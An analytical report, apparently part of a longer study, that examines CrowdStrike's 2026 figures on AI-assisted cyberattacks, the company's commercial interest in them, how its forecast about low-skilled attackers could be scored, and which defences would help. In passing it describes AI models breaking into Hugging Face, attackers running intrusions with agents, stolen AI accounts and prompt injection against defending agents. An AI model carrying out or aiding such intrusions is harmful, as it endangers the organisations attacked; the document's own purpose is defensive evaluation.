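It is also unclear whether CrowdStrike compared the same groups in both years or compared the AI users of 2025 with the AI users of 2024. A gang that carried out 100 attacks in each year and started using AI in 2025 would add nothing to the increase under the first method, but would add 100 attacks under the second, even though it was no more active. CrowdStrike says that most groups that took up AI attacked more often than in 2024, which suggests but doesn't prove that it used the first method.

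One group may account for a good part of the rise. FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, whose North Korean members get jobs at foreign companies under false identities, is one of CrowdStrike's main examples of AI use, and its activity doubled in 2025. The group is a well-organised state operation, very unlike the novices in the October warning.

The wording became looser as the figure spread. CrowdStrike (2026) announced in the headline of its press release that "AI-enabled attacks" had surged 89 per cent, and applied the same figure to "operations" and "activity" in the text. Palmer (2026) then opened *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* by reporting that the number of AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled, which may be true but isn't what CrowdStrike had measured.

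### 26 groups and almost half of all attacks

*Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) quotes Adam Meyers as saying in September that CrowdStrike had tracked "something like 26 agentic adversaries" in the previous 30 days, more than in the year before that. Meyers was counting groups, so the figure doesn't show how many victims each one had. The only example given with the figure, REVENANT SPIDER, used an agent "in the intrusion", which could mean the agent ran the whole operation or a single step.

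CrowdStrike was tracking more than 290 named groups and 150 unnamed ones, so 26 groups is about 6 per cent of the total. Many of the others were probably inactive that month, though. Some of the increase may also have come from analysts looking harder for agents.

CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said in a television interview broadcast on 2 December that almost half of the attacks the company had tracked in the previous month were AI-assisted, according to *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted* (Thoelcke, 2026). Thoelcke gives neither the number of attacks nor a definition of "AI-assisted", which could cover anything from an email corrected with AI to an intrusion run by agents.

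Investigators usually have to infer that an attacker used AI, because a fraudulent email written by a chatbot can look just like one written by a person. The true share could therefore be well above half if analysts miss such cases, or well below half if they too readily treat tidy code as a sign of AI.

| Figure | What CrowdStrike counted | Period | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 per cent rise | All attacks by groups that use AI | 2025 compared with 2024 | The number of attacks, and how much AI use qualifies a group |
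| 26 "agentic adversaries" | Groups of attackers | About 30 days before September 2026 | The number of attacks, and how much an agent must do |
| Almost half | Attacks with some help from AI | About a month before December 2026 | The total number of attacks, and what help qualifies |

The February figure is a growth rate and doesn't give AI's share of attacks, so these figures can't show that AI went from a fast-growing minority of attacks to half of them in under a year. By December's definition, whatever it is, the share in 2025 could have been 5 per cent or 40 per cent.

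The finding that AI agents set off suspicious-activity leads at 2.5 times the rate people do can be misread in the same way, because a lead is only something for CrowdStrike's hunters to look at. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), the company handles more than 14 million leads a day and sends customers about 36,000 alerts a year, which works out to roughly one alert for every 140,000 leads.

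### How AI use can rise while harm stays flat

The number and share of AI-assisted attacks can both rise fivefold without attacks doing more harm. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks in one year and use AI in 100 of them. Fifty attacks succeed, and the victims lose £5 million. The next year the same criminals use AI in 500 of their 1,000 attacks, because they have a chatbot write the emails they used to write themselves. Again 50 attacks succeed, and the victims lose £5 million.

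If agents were instead bringing in newcomers, or letting existing novices attack more organisations, the total number of intrusions would rise as well. CrowdStrike recorded only about 4 per cent more intrusions in the year to June 2026, after a 27 per cent increase the year before. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the new figure includes automated attacks, while the older one covered only intrusions with a person at the keyboard.

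CrowdStrike called the plateau "expected" and said it did not mean less risk. It attributes the plateau to attackers putting more time into complex campaigns and relying less on crude, high-volume ones. That is plausible, but it describes attackers becoming more skilled, whereas novices with agents would be expected to launch crude, high-volume attacks.

This means the boom in AI use that CrowdStrike reported for 2025 had not yet produced a boom in intrusions. It doesn't refute the forecast, because the four groups in the October report had only begun their attacks in May and the warning is about the twelve months after the report.

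### What CrowdStrike said before October

CrowdStrike's 2025 warning about lower-skilled attackers concerned scripts and malware. In February 2026 the company was still cautious about agents, writing that some attackers had used them for operations with little human oversight but had "evidently not adopted these methods at scale". Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Attacks Skirt Corporate Defenses With AI, Cloud Intrusions* (2026) reported this reservation. CrowdStrike thought moderately resourced criminals gained most from AI. Less sophisticated ones could attempt more complex attacks, but often made errors because they couldn't recognise mistakes in the AI's output. It expected the best-resourced and most capable groups to be the ones that used agents with little supervision.

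By August, CrowdStrike was describing AI as "embedded across modern adversary operations". The October report added the cases of the two less skilled groups that had succeeded with simple harnesses. This is a real change from February, and forecasters should revise their views in response to such cases.

Better models can't be the whole explanation. The group that attacked Argentine health-care organisations used Opus 4.5, which was already available when CrowdStrike wrote its February assessment. Attackers had presumably learned to do more with existing models. If so, agents could spread further among low-skilled attackers even without another jump in model ability.

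Kurtz has been much less careful than the company's analysts. CRN's *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026) reports that he told the company's annual conference, Fal.Con, on 1 September: "Every [attacker is] now operating with nation-state capabilities." If that were true, low-skilled hackers would have little room to become more dangerous. CrowdStrike was also still ranking its four groups by skill seven weeks later.

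Another of Kurtz's predictions can already be partly checked. Ehsan (2026), in *CrowdStrike’s CEO Says a Wave of Cyber Attacks Are Coming*, reported on 24 October that Kurtz expected new flaws in software behind most of the internet to set off a wave of break-ins. These were almost certainly the PHP2Shell flaws, and no such wave seems to have followed. One failed prediction is weak evidence, and loud warnings may have prevented some break-ins by getting people to install the fixes sooner. Still, it is a reason to trust Kurtz's forecasts less than the written findings of CrowdStrike's investigators.

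### What CrowdStrike has to gain

CrowdStrike sells protection against the danger it forecasts. In the same speech on 1 September, Kurtz launched SafeMind, a system that uses AI models to attack and defend a digital copy of a customer's network. CrowdStrike developed it with the chipmaker Nvidia. Kurtz's pitch was "Adversaries have frontier capabilities. Now you do too." Veiga (2026), in *AI-based cyberattacks reshape cybersecurity*, also lists automated "red and blue teaming", in which software plays both attacker and defender, among CrowdStrike's answers to AI attacks.

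Concern about AI has coincided with a lot of new business for CrowdStrike. In August, Kurtz told investors that the company had seen growth "ever since Mythos", meaning Anthropic's Mythos Preview (Alspach, 2026, *CrowdStrike Is ‘Cybersecurity's Infrastructure Layer’ For AI Era*). In the quarter that included the October warning, revenue rose 28 per cent to $1.58 billion, and the company added 58 per cent more in annual subscriptions than it had added a year earlier. Falcon Guardian, its product for securing customers' own AI agents, passed $100 million a year in subscriptions. Thoelcke reports that by early December the company's shares had more than doubled since the start of the year.

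CrowdStrike's share price became even more important a month after the warning, when the company agreed to buy Zscaler, another security company, for about $43.9 billion, entirely in its own shares, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026). Zscaler's owners would receive a fixed number of shares, so the offer is worth more to them when CrowdStrike's price is high.

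A warning about low-skilled hackers suits CrowdStrike particularly well commercially. A small manufacturer may reasonably think no foreign spy agency would bother with it. But if any low-skilled hacker with an AI agent could break in, the manufacturer has a reason to buy protection too.

A company in CrowdStrike's position would probably warn of growing danger whether or not the danger was growing, so the warning alone is weak evidence. That doesn't show the forecast is wrong, and the attacks CrowdStrike has documented are a better reason to take it seriously.

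### Why its evidence still counts

CrowdStrike sees evidence of attacks that academics and most governments can't. In August 2025, for example, someone published corrupted software packages that turned victims' own AI tools against them, and CrowdStrike dealt with more than 90 affected customers. Its researchers also have direct evidence that attackers look for AI that someone else pays for. In one of their traps, they left working login details in public view, and an intruder who found them tried to use a Claude model through the account in seven cloud regions.

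The company also publishes findings that don't help its sales. It judged that LAMEHUG, a Russian group's malware that uses a language model to generate commands, was not meaningfully more effective than ordinary malware. It said AI was mostly improving old methods of attack rather than creating new ones, and it published the 4 per cent figure. Meyers also said that victims of the four groups could have prevented the attacks by fixing ordinary problems, which does little to promote an expensive new system.

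Readers can check parts of CrowdStrike's account of the South Korean data thefts against the banks' own disclosures and Reuters' enquiries, but nobody outside the company can recalculate the 89 per cent or the "almost half".

The workload also appears to be real. Hindustan Times' *Google, CrowdStrike and Kroll struggle to handle surge in AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) describes three competing firms as overwhelmed. Kurtz said in December that organisations without a standing contract had to wait for help after a break-in. CrowdStrike's gross margin on professional services, which include this work, fell from 24 to 16 per cent, consistent with a company stretched by demand. But all three firms benefit from looking busy, and a queue for investigators isn't evidence of how skilled the attackers were.

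### How to score the forecast in October 2027

A fair test needs a definition of "low-skilled" that is set in advance. Analysts could judge skill from an attacker's notes and instructions to the agent, not from the commands the agent runs. An attacker might count as low-skilled if these records show that they couldn't explain or fix a failed step themselves. The analysts should decide this before learning how many victims the attacker had, because success makes people look skilled.

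The baseline should be the year to 21 October 2026. CrowdStrike could apply the definition to its records from that year and publish the result now. It would also have to compare the same customers in both years, or report victims per thousand customers, because a company that gains customers will find more intrusions even if the risk to each customer stays the same.

Total intrusions can hide a large change in the danger from low-skilled attackers. Suppose these attackers account for 2,000 of 10,000 victims in the baseline year, and their victims double while everyone else's stay level. Most people would say the low-skilled attackers had become much more dangerous, yet the total would rise by only 20 per cent, less than the increase in intrusions that CrowdStrike reported for the year to June 2025.

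Breakout time has a similar problem, although CrowdStrike has published it in the same form for years. The average for criminal groups fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 62 in 2023, before agents could have contributed much, and then to 29 in 2025. A further fall would be weak evidence about novices unless CrowdStrike reported their times separately. The series may also end, because Kurtz said in September that "breakout time is over" and that next year's report would need another metric.

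Counts of victims and losses should come from organisations that don't sell security, such as police forces, data-protection regulators and insurers. Their figures have gaps too, since many victims never report an attack and those who do seldom know who was behind it. But the gaps don't depend on what CrowdStrike sells, and if reporting rules stay the same, a large rise in victims or losses should still show up.

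Total losses need particular care because a few huge thefts can account for most of them. In February 2025, one North Korean group stole cryptocurrency worth $1.46 billion, as much as 146,000 thefts of $10,000 each. The typical loss per victim would be more informative about novices than the total. The number of victims and the sums involved can also move in opposite directions. In CrowdStrike's index of criminal activity for 2025, the average recorded ransom demand fell 81 per cent, while the number of victims named on ransomware gangs' websites rose 35 per cent. The company thinks part of the fall in demands came from fewer gangs publishing them.

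Even with all this in place, it will take time to learn whether the forecast was right. The FBI, for example, usually publishes its yearly totals of reported internet crime the following spring, so its 2027 figures are unlikely to appear until several months after the forecast period ends.

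## What did CrowdStrike tell defenders to do, and would it help?

Most of CrowdStrike's 2026 advice would help against low-skilled attackers who use agents, and some of the cheapest measures would help most. These attackers have relied mainly on preventable weaknesses, and an agent can't exploit a flaw that someone has already fixed. The more expensive measures, which detect intruders, matter most against attackers who would get in despite such fixes.

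The recommendations discussed here come from CrowdStrike's *Threat Hunting Report* of August 2026 and its *Global Threat Report* of February. CrowdStrike wrote them with every kind of attacker in mind, including spies and ransomware gangs. The October report's own list may differ.

The two lists share six of their seven headings. CrowdStrike's view of agents changed a lot between February and August, but its advice hardly changed. This suggests that defending against agents mostly means doing familiar things faster and more thoroughly.

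CrowdStrike doesn't rate its measures by how well they work against agents. The ratings in this table follow from how each measure works:

| Measure | What it interrupts | Effect on an agent compared with a person | New product needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix flaws and hide exposed systems | Initial access | The same, but there is less time to act | No |
| Stronger login checks | Initial access | About the same | Usually not |
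| Fewer rights for each account | Lateral movement and theft | Slightly weaker, because an agent can test more routes | No |
| Separate parts of the network | Lateral movement | Slightly weaker, for the same reason | Usually not |
| Check software from outside | Initial access | About the same | Usually not |
| Protect and limit AI accounts | The attacker's supply of tokens | Mainly affects agents | No |
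| Monitor all systems together | Everything after entry | Stronger if the agent is noisy, weaker if it is very fast | Usually |
| Hunt for hidden intruders | Everything after entry | Often too slow on its own | Usually, or a paid service |
| Train staff and rehearse attacks | Initial access and the response | About the same | No |

### Closing the easy ways in

In August, CrowdStrike advised defenders to keep looking for the weaknesses most likely to let an attacker in, such as serious software flaws and forgotten machines, and to fix those first. In February it had stressed internet-facing equipment such as firewalls. Few organisations can install every update within a day, but many could do so for the few machines exposed to the internet.

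Installing updates quickly matters because attackers now exploit flaws so soon after they become public. CrowdStrike reported that China-linked groups exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of someone publishing a demonstration exploit. A company that installs updates every Friday would leave such a flaw unpatched for three and a half days on average.

Taking a login page off the public internet can help even if the page has no known flaws. The attacker who broke into more than 600 firewalls in early 2026 found them by searching for exposed login pages, and so would probably have missed a firewall whose page was hidden.

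Stronger login checks protect against stolen and guessed passwords. CrowdStrike recommends "phishing-resistant" multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password, such as a physical key or a passkey stored on a phone. Either one works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page can't capture anything useful. An agent can try common passwords all day, but guessing one won't let it in if every account also requires a key or passkey.

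Attackers have been adapting to this with device code phishing. They start a login on their own device and persuade the victim to approve it on the real website, where the victim's key works normally. CrowdStrike says monthly attempts rose 15-fold in six months. Organisations therefore also need rules about which devices may log in.

One intrusion that CrowdStrike describes shows how long such a rule can delay attackers. In August 2025 COZY BEAR, a group the company links to Russia, tricked someone at an American non-governmental organisation into handing over a login code. Minutes after logging in, the group failed to open the victim's email because the organisation allowed only registered devices. It spent several hours over three days trying to get around the rule, and did not set up lasting access until day 31.

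The rule gave defenders weeks to notice a state-backed intruder. It might give them less time against an agent, because an agent could try the same variations much faster. But COZY BEAR also had to keep persuading people to send it codes, and an agent couldn't make them reply any sooner.

The same case shows the limits of staff training, which is also on both lists. A person the group contacted became suspicious and sensibly asked for confirmation by email. But the group also controlled the real email account of the person it was impersonating, and sent the confirmation from there. Calling a known phone number would have been safer. Training should still stop some cruder attempts, and it needs no new product.

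### Limiting what one login can reach

Some attackers will get a working login anyway, often by buying one. CrowdStrike advises organisations to give each account only the access its owner needs, and to divide the network so that an intruder on one machine can't easily reach the rest.

Suppose a company has 200 computers and a receptionist's login works on all of them. An agent with that login can search every one. If the login works on only three computers, the agent has to find another flaw or password before it can go further. A person would face the same obstacle, but an agent can check every permitted route, including an old shared folder that everyone has forgotten. Defenders therefore have to be more thorough than they used to be.

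These measures are especially useful against novices with agents because they make lateral movement harder, the stage where novices most need an agent's help. They rarely require new software, but someone has to know which employees need which systems and have time to keep that list up to date.

CrowdStrike also tells organisations to check the outside software they build into their own products. North Korea-linked groups had planted malicious code in 131 packages for building AI systems. This advice matters to software companies but is less relevant to the October warning, which is about low-skilled hackers, because these groups are professionals.

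### Keeping attackers away from other people's AI

CrowdStrike says the main barrier for attackers is their token budget, and only its advice on securing AI addresses that barrier. The company recommends that defenders list every AI account and access key, protect them like other passwords, and watch for unusual use or sudden rises in cost.

In the LLMjacking case with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, a spending limit could have cut off the requests during the attack. A monthly check of the bill would have come far too late. Setting a limit takes a few minutes if the AI provider offers one.

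However, much of the benefit of protecting AI keys goes to people outside the company that owns them. The French-speaking hacktivist used stolen access to Claude in spring 2026 to attack political parties unconnected to the owners of that access. A company deciding how much to spend on protecting its keys will naturally think about its own bill, not about the strangers an attacker might target with them. AI providers are better placed to deal with this, for example by setting low default limits.

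The measure also does nothing about attackers who pay for cheap models or run downloadable ones.

### Catching an intruder who is already inside

Many attackers will no longer target an organisation that closes the easy ways in. Detection is meant to find intruders before they do much damage.

CrowdStrike recommends combining records from laptops, cloud services, login systems and other sources. An intruder may do only one slightly odd thing in each place, such as logging in from a new city and then opening an unusual number of files. Neither would justify an urgent response alone, but together they might. Threat hunters look for such patterns without waiting for an alert.

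An agent's speed can help defenders detect it. On 8 January 2026 CrowdStrike's hunters found a criminal using an American technology company's cloud account to mine cryptocurrency. Each request to start a new machine looked legitimate on its own, but the attacker had sent several thousand, at a pace that strongly suggested automation. CrowdStrike doesn't say that an AI agent was responsible, and an ordinary script could have sent them. But an agent issuing a command every three seconds would stand out in a similar way.

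An experienced operator could tell the agent to slow down and would lose little by doing so, particularly when attacking 200 organisations at once. A novice is less likely to think of this or to know what a normal pace looks like. Detection should therefore work better against unskilled attackers than against experts who use the same agent, at least until harness developers make the agent harder to notice.

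Detection works only on machines that have it, and Trent notes that VAPOR PANDA's agents deliberately avoided those machines. If an organisation protects 95 of its 100 computers, an agent can quickly check all 100 and find the five that are unprotected. For a customer that already pays for protection, finding unprotected machines may be a better use of money than buying another product.

CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, has pointed out that detection can fail. Over the summer, OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. According to CRN, Kurtz said the damage stayed limited because the agents had a limited goal, not because security tools stopped them. Kurtz was arguing for new AI products, and the models were among the strongest available. Still, the incident is a reason not to rely on detection alone if novices may soon have models of similar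 ability.

### What can a human team do in 29 minutes?

In 2025, criminals took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first machine they compromised to a second. The fastest case CrowdStrike recorded took 27 seconds. Adam Meyers concluded that defenders have to be faster than attackers.

Suppose security software raises an alert five minutes after a break-in. An analyst opens it eight minutes later and takes another 12 to confirm it is real. That leaves four minutes to disconnect the machine. A team with someone always at a screen can manage this, though no team could do it in 27 seconds. If the team has to phone an engineer at three in the morning, it probably can't disconnect the machine in time even on the longer schedule.

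The average may make the task look easier than it is. A few very slow intrusions can raise an average, so more than half of these criminals probably took less than 29 minutes.

Defenders who miss the deadline may still have time to limit the loss, because an intruder on a second machine still has to find something worth taking. But some thefts involve no second machine. SNARKY SPIDER, a criminal group that tricks employees over the phone, once went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. The files were in an online service that the account could already open. Breakout time is of little use in judging attacks like this, and limits on what each account can download would probably help more than a faster analyst.

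Good preventive security can give the human team much more time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed more than 15 hours to take over the British AI Security Institute's hardened test network, which nobody was monitoring. A real security team would have had most of a day to notice the attack. The 29-minute average comes from real victims, many of whom presumably had weaker defences.

### The case for automatic response

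CrowdStrike's *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire* argues that AI agents will outpace any defender who relies on people to respond. It cites a campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work on its own. Software can disconnect a laptop or lock an account within seconds of an alert, at any hour.

CrowdStrike also describes the techniques in that campaign as surprisingly conventional. This partly weakens its argument, because ordinary prevention works best against conventional techniques. Automatic response is most valuable when prevention has failed and the attacker is moving quickly.

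The main danger is false alarms. Suppose a company has 10,000 logins a day, and its software flags one in every 1,000 harmless logins as an attack. If it locks every flagged account, it will wrongly lock out about ten employees a day, or 3,650 a year. The company might face one real break-in in that time. Employees would soon demand that the company turn the system off.

An attacker could also set off the defences on purpose. Someone who can't get into a hospital's network might still be able to make its security software lock the doctors out. And an error by a security company can affect all its customers at once, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did in July 2024. That update was not an automatic response to an attack, but it shows how much damage trusted security software can do when it fails.

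AI agents that defend a network could also be misled, because they have to read files and messages that an attacker may have written to deceive them. CrowdStrike tells customers to protect their own AI systems against this kind of attack, known as prompt injection. A defending agent with permission to shut down servers would be an attractive target.

Companies are also giving agents other kinds of access. The headline of TECH+'s *AIエージェントは悪意がなくても内部脅威に、どう防ぐ？* (2026), a Japanese interview with CrowdStrike's field technology chief, Fabio Fratucello, describes AI agents as a potential insider threat even without malicious intent. An agent with broad rights can do harm through a simple mistake, so the advice about limiting accounts applies to agents as much as to employees.

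A sensible compromise depends on how easily someone can undo the response. Disconnecting one laptop for half an hour does little harm, so software can do it on moderate evidence. Shutting down a hospital's patient records could endanger people, so a human should make that decision even if it takes ten minutes longer. Although CrowdStrike advocates using AI against AI-equipped attackers, it says that human experts always make the final decision in its own threat hunting.

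### How much of this is already standard advice?

The parts of CrowdStrike's advice that would help most against unskilled attackers are not new. Since 2014 the British government has backed Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme for basic security that the National Cyber Security Centre oversees. It covers firewalls, secure settings, security updates, user accounts and protection against malware. Doing all of this properly would close most of the routes investigators have seen novices use.

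The two differ most in what they add to these basics. Cyber Essentials doesn't expect a small firm to employ threat hunters or bring all its security records together. CrowdStrike, which sells both services, recommends them. A bank or a ministry probably needs both, but a small organisation shouldn't treat the seven headings as equally urgent.

CrowdStrike's figures also show a weakness in the government's Cyber Essentials scheme, which has long given organisations 14 days to install fixes for serious flaws. That was reasonable when attackers needed weeks to build an exploit, but it is far too long for an internet-facing flaw that attackers exploit within a day. Asking small firms to install every fix within 24 hours would be unrealistic, but automatic updates, or online services whose providers install the fixes, would get many of them close to that without extra staff.

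### Can small organisations follow the advice?

A dental practice with ten employees has nobody to watch alerts at night or run a simulated attack. It can still turn on automatic updates, require a second login step, remove administrator rights from everyday accounts and close any remote access it doesn't use. These steps don't normally require a new product, though the practice may have to pay someone for a day or two to set them up.

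It should also keep a copy of its data disconnected from the network and occasionally check that it can restore the data. Neither of CrowdStrike's lists of recommendations mentions backups. A disconnected backup doesn't prevent a break-in or stop anyone from publishing stolen records, but it lets a victim recover from ransomware or from an AI agent that has wrecked files by mistake, and it works equally well whether the attacker is a novice or an expert.

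There is good reason to expect unskilled attackers to reach small organisations early. Attackers who don't care whom they breach will take whatever is easiest. A thief who spends a day on each break-in needs to make at least a day's income from it, but if an agent does the same job for a few dollars, even a small firm's data may be worth stealing.

The evidence that AI has already made low-skilled hackers more dangerous is mixed. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reports a Reuters survey of 16 companies that respond to break-ins, sell technology or insure against attacks. Most reported sharp increases in October, and many put the rise between 30 and 100 per cent. At Rapid7, incidents were up 41 per cent on the year before. Its vice president Christiaan Beek said that lower-level intrusions were surging while severe ones stayed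 level.

Unskilled attackers breaking into more badly defended organisations would produce the pattern Rapid7 found. The pattern could also mean that defenders were catching intruders earlier, or that alarm over PHP2Shell led customers to report minor incidents they would normally have ignored. The survey doesn't sort victims by size or attackers by skill, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

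Sophos and Huntress, which both have many smaller customers, reported no rise in October incidents compared with a year earlier. That counts somewhat against the idea that small organisations suffered first. But Arctic Wolf, which serves many mid-sized organisations, reported an increase of about two-thirds. All these companies mostly see victims who can pay for security, so a small charity that discovers a break-in and tells nobody would not appear in their counts.

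The survey gives clearer evidence that victims may have to wait for help. The Israeli company Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had between January and June. A standing contract spares victims the wait, but small organisations are less likely to have one. Claims Journal also reports that one American firm agreed to pay a ransomware gang and was told to wait because the criminals were too busy.

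A small organisation can prepare for this by finding out in advance whom to call. Its insurance policy may include emergency help, and the company that manages its computers may be able to disconnect them at night. The organisation also needs these phone numbers on paper, because an attack may lock the computer that stores them.
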